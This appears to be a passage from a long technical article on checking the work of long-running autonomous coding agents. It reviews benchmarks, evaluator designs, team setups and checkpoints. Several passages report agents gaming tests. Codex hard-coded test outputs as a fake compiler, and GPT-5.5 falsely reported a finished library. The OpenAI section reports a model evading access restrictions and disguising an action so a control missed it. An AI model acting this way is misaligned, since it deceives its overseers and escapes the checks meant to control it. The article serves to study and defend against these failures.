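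However, the addition task may make harm from earlier errors look easier to avoid than it is. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why their errors did no harm. An agent on the migration can't ignore its earlier work, because module 30 may call code the agent wrote for module 3.

### One hundred change requests

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long agents last when they have to keep changing their own code. An agent builds a small web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 successive requests, each with five changes, such as adding or renaming a field. Hidden tests check the server after every request, and the scenario ends at the first failure the agent doesn't repair. The study tested seven open-weight models, with 20 scenarios for each combination of model and harness.

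Without test results or retries, the best combination passed an average of 6.2 turns. A constant success rate of 86% per request, or about 97% for each of the five changes in a request, would give the same average, so the score alone doesn't show that agents got worse as they went on.

Agents often accepted empty values in fields where the instructions prohibited them, even though the instructions were in the project folder throughout. Sobal and colleagues think the agents paid less attention to the instructions as the context grew. This is a plausible reading of the logs, but they did not isolate the effect as Sinha and colleagues did.

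Detailed feedback helped far more than extra attempts. In the OpenCode harness, the model GLM-5 averaged 4.5 turns with no feedback or retries. With two retries per request and only a message that the hidden tests had failed, it averaged 10.7. With the same retries and specific error messages from those tests, it averaged 57. An agent that rereads its own code at the end of a run has less information than one that knows only that the tests failed.

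The harness also affected how many turns a model lasted. GLM-5 averaged 15.1 turns in another harness, Mini-SWE, with the same retries and detailed feedback. Some sessions ended because a model tried to call a tool during compaction, or because an agent shut down its own harness with an overly broad command for closing programs. These failures are at least easy to notice in the morning. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because one set of runs with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $22,700. Its turn counts are therefore weak evidence of how long the leading models last.

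### Larger programs and thinner tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that addresses the quality of the check more directly. Agents were asked to build 30 systems programs, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They could see and run tests of individual features, while held-out tests combined those features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test would do all three in one query.

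The researchers measured the difference between the two results:

```
gap = visible-test pass rate - held-out-test pass rate
```

The held-out tests added no requirements beyond the written specification, and a reference program passed both sets of tests. A program that met the specification would therefore have a gap of zero.

Every model could score nearly full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models, though even the strongest had one. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it is a rough guide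 to the risk in any one project.

In the most extreme documented case, Codex had to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

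Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts didn't share the information needed for a combined query. This is closer to an ordinary design error than to cheating, but the agent's test report would look equally good in either case.

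The gap may grow partly because the benchmark's larger programs had about as many visible tests as its smaller ones, so each test had much more code to cover.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

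A compiler outside the main experiment fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under what Zhao and colleagues describe as continuous human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 test programs. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the original suite didn't include. The supervision may have helped as much as the tests did, so we can't tell from this one example which made the gap smaller.

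Adding tests doesn't always narrow the gap. Letting agents see tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task, as agents struggled to satisfy more demands on closely connected code.

### More work against the same check

Larger programs are also harder, so the results on program size can't show how the gap changes as an agent keeps working. Zhao and colleagues therefore tracked the gap as agents refined the same program. The gap did not disappear with more steps, and the worst gaps often grew.

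An earlier study by the same group, described in an appendix, found a clearer trend. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast the code ran in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Some of that growth may be unavoidable, since an agent can't have a false improvement until it improves the visible score. But the results show that another 90 steps can add many apparent successes without adding as many real ones.

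The group also had agents review their own history for signs of exploiting the score. Reviewing after every improvement reduced the share of tasks with only an apparent gain from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a second set of tasks that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Telling an agent to pause and criticise its work during the night therefore does not reliably solve the problem.

Repeated testing can also change what an agent builds. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuild a data table from one web framework, React, as a reusable library for another, Angular. A library has no screen of its own, so the 222 browser tests ran on a demonstration app that was supposed to use it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which failed, but not read the test code.

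The six runs without access to the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 scored 221 or 222. In the other, GPT-5.5 never ran the suite, and its library scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs (two of Claude's six and five of GPT-5.5's six), the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration app, leaving the matching part of the library unused or missing. In one of these, GPT-5.5 reported a finished reimplementation and "222 passed", but it had produced a single 1,758-line file and no library.

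To confirm that a part was unused, the researchers replaced its main code with an instruction to do nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. The same change to a library that Claude's demonstration app did use made 12 of them fail. A developer could check the migration in a similar way by disabling the new library in a separate copy of the project. If the tests that depend on it still pass, the converted code may not be using it.

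The prompt made a difference for Claude, which used the library properly in all three runs when told to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Given the same instruction, GPT-5.5 bypassed much of the library in two of its three runs. Ma and colleagues did not vary the length of the runs, and 18 runs on one task can't show how common the problem is. But their result concerns how agents use a check they can run repeatedly, and an overnight run gives them time to run it many times.

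### Failures that OpenAI's earlier tests missed

An agent that keeps trying can also fail in ways that a less persistent one would not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

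In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on the submission. In another case, an automated control blocked an action, and the model disguised it so that the control no longer detected it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something a person would not approve.

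Persistence is a mixed benefit in an overnight run. If an agent stops at a locked test file, the developer can see that the job is unfinished, but an agent that works until 03:00 to get around the lock may break the restriction and leave a job that looks finished.

OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs.
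- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

The second change responded to OpenAI's finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which is the most direct evidence in its account that length itself does harm. The company reported that training for this kept the model within its instructions for longer, but gave no figures for either finding. Some models also wrap up early near the context limit, but that is a separate problem, since a model can keep working hard after losing track of a constraint.

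OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, though it could not reproduce every one exactly. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but this covers only limited internal use. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a later incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment.

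### Newer models and longer tasks

Strong evidence shows that newer models can complete longer tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured as the time a human expert would need, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can work unattended for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

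*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

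The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

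The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If every extra minute carried the same independent risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks would be clearly harder than the two-minute ones.

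A 50% success rate is too low for a developer who wants to rely on the morning report. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Under the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, a 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of a 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Errors are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

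Better models should still make self-checked work more reliable. In the invented example above, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would let the agent take 1,000 steps instead of 100 before about 10% of its passing runs contained an error. The benefit disappears if the developer also gives the agent a job ten times as long, and it depends on the agent's check staying as good as before. Time horizons don't measure the quality of that check. METR scores the work with its own automatic tests, and people review runs that look like reward hacking, so the agent's assessment of its own work doesn't affect the score.

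Progress has been weaker on tasks without automatic tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. A longer time horizon is therefore better evidence that an agent can get a migration's 200 tests to pass than that it can tell whether those tests cover the whole migration.

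## Separate evaluators and the evidence they can see

One remedy for lenient self-grading is to have a second model grade the work in a new session. This should at least avoid self-attribution bias, because the second model has no earlier turns of its own. But it can judge only from the evidence it has. If it reads only the first agent's account of the migration, it may well confirm a mistake that one real invoice would have exposed.

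### Transcript evidence and outside evidence

Transcript evidence is what a checker takes from the transcript of the agent's session. Outside evidence is what the checker gathers itself, for example by running tests, reading a database or operating the program. The evaluator behind Claude Code's `/goal` has only transcript evidence. An evaluator that gathers outside evidence could start the converted service, create an invoice for 100 and read the stored total.

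You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the same difference as one between passive and active judges:

```
passive judge:  verdict = J(work, supplied context)
active judge:   choose a check -> observe the result -> update -> repeat -> verdict
```

If the deciding fact is in neither the work nor the supplied context, a passive judge may guess well, but even a more capable one can't recover the fact. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much this matters by changing what a judge saw while keeping its model and instructions the same. In one example, a user asked how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that its sources did not say. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found a price per square foot in the first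 source.

On a benchmark of factual claims, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. These were short text tasks, not agent runs, and only 32 of the researchers' 81 predictions met the standard they had set in advance, but the effect of the source is large enough to take seriously.

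In the same experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced it by 2 to 5 percentage points. For a ten-hour run, an evaluator may do better with a short file containing the request, the changed lines and the last test output than with the whole transcript.

People also find it hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent checked its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators independently read 40 records of agent runs and judged whether each contained any verification. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

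A checker that relies on outside evidence may fail to get it. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports on agents that operate ordinary applications. On three benchmarks, a judge model passed 15% to 28% of the tasks that had failed. A verifier that inspected the application before writing its checks passed only 5% to 14% of them, but it reached a verdict in just 70% to 82% of cases. For an overnight run, "undecided" is a useful result as long as the harness doesn't treat it as a pass.

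### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which separate agents plan, write and test an application. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It avoids detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The generator then writes the application one feature at a time, in blocks of work called sprints, and the evaluator tests the result of each sprint by operating the application.

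Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on what "done" means. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator sends back changes until both accept the plan. They communicate through files, so the agreement doesn't depend on either agent's memory of the conversation. One sprint, for a level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The agents settle the criteria before any code is written, so the generator can't later redefine "done" to match what it built.

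The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It checks the pages, the server's responses and the state of the database, then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any one of them falls short. After a failure, the generator receives a detailed description of what went wrong.

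For the migration, such an agreement might require that an invoice for 100 appears in the database with a total of 120, and that a lost connection produces `NewLibError`. The evaluator would check both by using the service. It would catch the missing tax even if the agent had weakened the invoice test.

Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent by having each build the game-making program. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to input. In the harness's version, the company's engineer could move a character and play, although a wall too high to jump soon ended the game. According to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

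This comparison is weak evidence about the evaluator alone. The harness also had a planner, which turned one sentence into 16 features, and ran 18 times as long. Each setup had only one run. The evaluator's logs are better evidence for it because they record specific faults that the generator left in work it had treated as finished.

In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test the obvious path through a feature and miss subtler bugs. The engineer read those logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even the improved evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took many clicks to reach.

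Anthropic concludes that developers can make a separate evaluator strict much more easily than they can make a generator critical of its own work, though the evaluator is not strict by default because it is still a language model judging a language model's output. Anthropic's evaluator became strict because a person repeatedly compared its verdicts with the product. A developer who copies the three-agent design without doing this may get an evaluator like Anthropic's early one, which excused the problems it found.

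### When the evaluator is worth its cost

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic simplified the harness. The new model could work for more than two hours without dividing the job into sprints, so the evaluator checked the application only at the end of a build. Some tasks that had needed an evaluator with Opus 4.5 no longer did, and using one on them only added expense. The evaluator remained useful for work near the limit of what the model could do reliably alone.

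A music production program, which took about four hours and $124 to build, was near that limit. In its first review, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording sound. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator had no good way to judge the music itself.

The limit changes with each model, and other parts of a harness can also become unnecessary as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of context resets, which replace a long session with a fresh one. Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it rushed to finish as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 did not, so the resets became "dead weight".

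The company has since turned the separate evaluator into a product feature called outcomes. The user writes a rubric, and a grader with its own context window applies it and gives the agent feedback on what to change. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points in the company's tests, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This fits the engineer's observation, but the typical gain is unclear because the figure is a maximum. The separate context window keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader, but it doesn't determine what the grader can inspect.

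Anthropic's advice on cost concerns whether an evaluator improves the product, but a developer reading the report at 08:00 needs to know whether that night's run worked. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of migrations like this one (an invented rate). An evaluator can't improve the average result much, but without one the developer can't tell a successful run from the one in twenty that fails. A check can be worth paying for even when the agent usually succeeds, if an unnoticed failure would be expensive.

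### One agent and three gates

Anthropic's comparison changed several things at once, whereas *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) changed only the check. In that study, an agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application to attract more sign-ups. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and a gate accepted or rejected it. The software published accepted changes and restored the last accepted version after a rejection.

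The researchers compared three gates:

- **The agent's own word.** The gate accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why the edit would help.
- **A stronger judge.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the changed lines and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier.
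- **Measured sign-ups.** The gate accepted a change only if the number of sign-ups rose.

The visitors were simulated. A program calculated each visitor's chance of signing up from four properties of the site: whether the page had a clear start button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so a bad change could not look good by luck. The agent had no network route to this program. The researchers confirmed this at the start of every run by checking that the agent could not obtain a secret text stored there.

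Each gate had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Gate | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Best result reached | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own word | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none, so its claims did not help identify which changes had worked. In one run under the first gate, three good changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email field and a customer's quotation. Sign-ups fell to 91, but a morning report based on the agent's claims would have listed all six changes as improvements.

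The judge was stricter but not much more accurate. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. These percentages come from small counts, apparently 4 of 9 accepted changes and 3 of 8 improvements. Since 56% of all the agent's changes failed to help, accepting changes at random would have had an error rate not far above the judge's.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It rejected two rewrites, citing broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out a page's size from the files, but not how much the extra size would reduce sign-ups, because that depended on the simulated visitors.

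To check this explanation, Park and Choi ran the same gates on a task where the files showed whether a change had succeeded. The page had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now made no false acceptances or false rejections. Of the changes accepted by the gate that relied on the agent's own report, 50% were still useless, because that gate didn't compare anything with the requirements.

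An earlier version of this second experiment cut off part of the judge's input and left out the changed lines. In that version, 17% of the changes the judge accepted brought no improvement. A judge that sees only the current files can confuse "the page meets the requirements" with "this change helped meet them". An evaluator of the migration likewise needs both the 18:00 version and the final one.

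### How far the sign-up result goes

Park and Choi call their study a pilot, and it has one agent model, one judge model and three runs of each gate. That is enough to show that a capable judge can fail in this way, but not how often, and more runs could change the order of the final results. The third gate's error rate is 0% by definition, because that gate accepts only measured increases.

The researchers changed their main definition after registering it. Originally, a false improvement was an accepted change with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three gates have an error rate of zero, because every useless change the first two accepted had reduced sign-ups. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which is more sensible, and the paper gives results under both. But the researchers chose it late, and they had not formally frozen their registered plan before the pilot.

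The simulation may also have made the judge's task unusually hard. The researchers set the weights that made additions such as customer praise harmful, and the judge might have done better with other weights. They reply that real website experiments often contradict expert opinion in the same way, and they cite reports that about two-thirds of plausible ideas fail to help. This evidence supports the general pattern but not the 44% figure.

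Outside evidence protects against a false account of the work, but the measured gate still made a mistake because its metric was poorly chosen. When the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, simulated sign-ups rose, and the gate counted this as progress. The judge rejected the same kind of change on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts. The study recorded this as one of the judge's three wrong rejections, although many site owners would agree with the judge.

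Real sign-ups would also arrive slowly and vary by chance. On a site with 30 sign-ups a night, one night's count can't show whether a new headline added two. The migration is easier to check, because the old service's output shows immediately and exactly what each invoice should contain.

### Why studies of judge models disagree

Judge models look dependable in some studies and useless in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judges had to find out and whether they could see it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) adds a result for recent models, so the age of the judges can also be considered.

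| Study | What the judge had to decide | What it examined | Judge models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | whether code cheated | problem and final code | GPT-5 | missed no known case |
| Park and Choi, visible task | whether a change met stated requirements | files and changes | unnamed | no errors |
| Park and Choi, sign-ups | whether sign-ups rose | files and changes | unnamed | 44% of acceptances wrong |
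| Advani | whether a customer's task was done | record of the run | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older | AUROC of 0.64 at best |
| Cuadron and Gupta | whether code was correct | finished code | include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | right 53% of the time |

A judge that reads the code can see a hard-coded answer, but it can't see from the code whether a refund reached a database or whether visitors liked a page. The two rows for Park and Choi are the best evidence for this explanation, because the judge was the same and only the location of the answer changed.

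The age of the models explains less. Newer judges might do better than Advani's with the same records, but the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study included some of 2026's strongest models, and they were barely better than chance at deciding whether finished code was correct. Correctness depends on the code, so missing evidence doesn't fully explain their poor results. A reviewer has to work out how a program behaves in situations that nobody has listed, which is much harder than noticing a table of stored answers.

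The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the results of Khullar and colleagues, whose models could separate working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in a new conversation. The results probably differ because the mistakes did. The agents in the newer study submitted code only after they believed it was right, usually because it passed tests they had written themselves, so the remaining errors were probably hard to see. Similarly, an evaluator on an overnight run checks work from which the agent has already removed the obvious faults.

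An evaluator that collects its own evidence is not always better. You et al. compared five such evaluators on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether an evaluator can tell which of two answers people would prefer, and running a program or searching a database may not help much with that.

### Tests from a model that has not seen the code

An evaluator can get outside evidence by writing tests from the specification and running them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose doing this in two stages. A separate verifier first writes tests from the requirements and the program's public interface, without seeing the code, so that the builder's misunderstandings can't influence them. Once these tests are locked, the verifier reads the code and adds tests where a fault could still go unnoticed.

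The researchers planted 46 faults in three services and compared the verifier's tests with those the builder wrote for itself. A verifier in a new context caught more of the faults, by a statistically clear margin. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification. But it occasionally wrote a test with a wrong expected result, so a developer can't treat every failure it reports as a fault in the code.

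A verifier from another company caught no additional faults. This is some evidence that a new context matters more than a different model, which favors the cheaper option. But the builder's original programs were correct, so the study didn't test cases where the builder had misread the specification, which is where a different model should help most.

### What the evaluator sends back

An agent that revises good work in response to a poor evaluation can make it worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers that had to meet a list of constraints. The first answers met 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the share fell to 70% and kept falling with each further round. The share was 87% when the models were simply told to revise, and 90% when they were given an accurate list of failures. The harm was nearly as great when the judge had seen the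 user's request but not the constraints.

During the migration, an evaluator that hasn't been given the tax rule might recommend simplifying the invoice code. If the agent follows that feedback, each round of review could move the service further from what the developer wanted. The evaluator needs the same constraints as the agent, including any the developer added after the original request.

A correct verdict can help an agent even without an explanation. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Without feedback, agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair their work. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this minimal feedback, and between a quarter and a half when they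 were also told which test had failed. The repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

In the sign-up experiment, extra detail made little difference. The average final result was 110.0 when the measured gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected", and 113.0 when it also returned the numbers. Three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The tasks also differ, because Park and Choi's software automatically restored the last good version after a rejection, while the coding agents had to find and repair the fault.

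Detailed feedback can also teach an agent to satisfy the evaluator. Sion and April recommend keeping the tests hidden and returning one example that reproduces the fault, such as "an invoice for 100 is stored with a total of 100". Anthropic saw a milder form of this in web design, where a phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria made the designs look more alike.

### Agents in teams check less

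A harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator is a small team, and a large migration may also use many helper agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all used the same Claude model, and found that agents in a team may check less than one agent working alone.

In their main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was about 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference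 was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

The researchers then had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. For Mythos Preview, each of these happened less often in teams. Agents tended to stay within their assigned module, and some that saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models tested, the three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the difference in safety. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out.

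Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried having separate reviewers, other coders or the manager review the code, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked best to combine having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work with making one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any file.

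That coder both tests and repairs, which Sion and April advise against because a verifier that fixes code becomes another builder, biased toward its own work. The two recommendations are compatible if the harness keeps a separate evaluator for the final check. The coder in charge makes sure the whole system gets run during the night, and the evaluator decides whether the result is acceptable.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams did 3 to 17 points worse, and the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other. Both tasks also required agents to choose between conflicting goals, which an ordinary migration may not do.

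Work can still go unassigned in the migration. If eight helpers each convert five modules, they can all truthfully report that their own tests pass even if none has started the whole service. The developer can prevent this at 18:00 by assigning one agent to run all 40 modules together and compare the invoices with those from the old version.

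## Checkpoints that can be inspected and undone

Suppose this comparison shows at 06:00 that the new invoices have lost their tax. The agent or the developer then has to find the change that caused the fault and undo it without losing the rest of the night's work. Checkpoints make this possible because each one is a saved state of the work that a person can inspect, compare with others and restore. If the run left only its final files, the developer has to search one large change and can go back only to 18:00.

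### What a checkpoint should record

Saved files show what the code was at a given time, but not whether it worked or why the agent changed it. A useful checkpoint also holds the test results from that moment, the command that produced them, the remaining tasks and the reason for the change. The entry for module 17 might look like this:

```
checkpoint:     27            time: 23:00
commit:         a41f9c2
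files changed:  src/invoices.js, tests/invoices.js
reason:         old invoice call has no direct equivalent; used createInvoice()
command:        npm test -- tests/invoices.js
result:         exit code 0; 12 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
last full run:  checkpoint 25; 200 passed
database:       test-db-snapshot-27
modules:        16 passing, 1 failing (module 9), 23 not started
next:           module 18
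```

A commit is a saved version in Git, the program that keeps the project's history. The harness should fill in the command, exit code and counts, because an agent typing them itself could make the same errors it could make in a report. Only the agent can supply the reason. Every test in this entry passed, but the list of changed files includes a test file that the developer had told the agent not to change. The developer can open that file and find the weakened invoice assertion.

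Later agents also need to know the reasons for each step. In an article published by O'Reilly, a developer describes using background agents to repair 15 sets of reusable instructions for Claude Code. The agents rewrote 13, and three of the rewrites had new faults. One agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had written down what the step was for.

### Commits, task lists and progress files

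The simplest design is one commit for each finished unit of work, which in the migration means one per module. The developer can then revert module 17 alone, as long as no later module depends on it.

Claude Code also saves checkpoints automatically, but they suit sessions with a person present. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves one before each user prompt, so a run that starts from a single prompt at 18:00 may have only one. The checkpoints don't cover changes made by shell commands or most edits by helper agents. If the agent converted ten modules with one search-and-replace shell command, the rewind feature could not restore them. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well.

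Commits record what the agent has finished, but not what remains. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude failed while building a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Sometimes it attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half-written. At other times, Claude saw in a later session how much already existed and declared the job done. To fix this, Anthropic had Claude write a list of more than 200 features in the first session and mark them all as failing, so that any unchecked feature would count as unfinished.

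The 200 tests can't serve as this list in the migration, because they all pass on the old code at 18:00. The list should instead contain the 40 modules, each marked "failing" until a search finds no trace of the old library in it and its tests pass on the converted code. A script should run these checks and change the marks, because if the agent updates them itself, the list is only another self-report.

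A new session has no memory of the previous one, so the agent also keeps a progress file. Anthropic's prompting guide suggests that each new session read this file, the test results and the Git log, then run a basic test of the whole application before adding anything. The test is important because the previous session wrote the progress file and may have wrongly recorded, for example, that modules 1 to 16 work. Without the test, the new session would build on those faulty modules. The file should also contain the developer's original request word for word. Osmani (2026) warns in *Long-running Agents* that a goal loses detail as an agent repeatedly summarises it.

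An append-only log lets a run continue after the harness crashes. In its hosted service for long runs, Anthropic keeps this log outside both the harness and the environment where the agent's code runs, so a new harness can read it and continue from the last event. In the company's earlier design, all three shared one container, and the session was lost if that container failed. The log doesn't restore files, so a run still needs commits.

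### Keeping a change only if it passes

A harness can also return to the last good version whenever a change fails a test, as the measured gate did in Park and Choi's sign-up experiment. The O'Reilly article describes an overnight run of this kind, based on a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent could edit one file, a script that trains a small language model, and each experiment trained the model for five minutes. The agent kept the commit if the model's score beat the best so far and reverted it otherwise.

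By morning the agent had run 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The model's error had fallen by 5.9%, and its memory use from 44 to 17 gigabytes. But experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, so the developer read the logs. A linter, a program that checks and tidies code, had been changing one of the learning-rate settings from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The experiments therefore ran with 0.3 even though the commits contained 0.5. The developer estimates that this wasted about four hours of computing.

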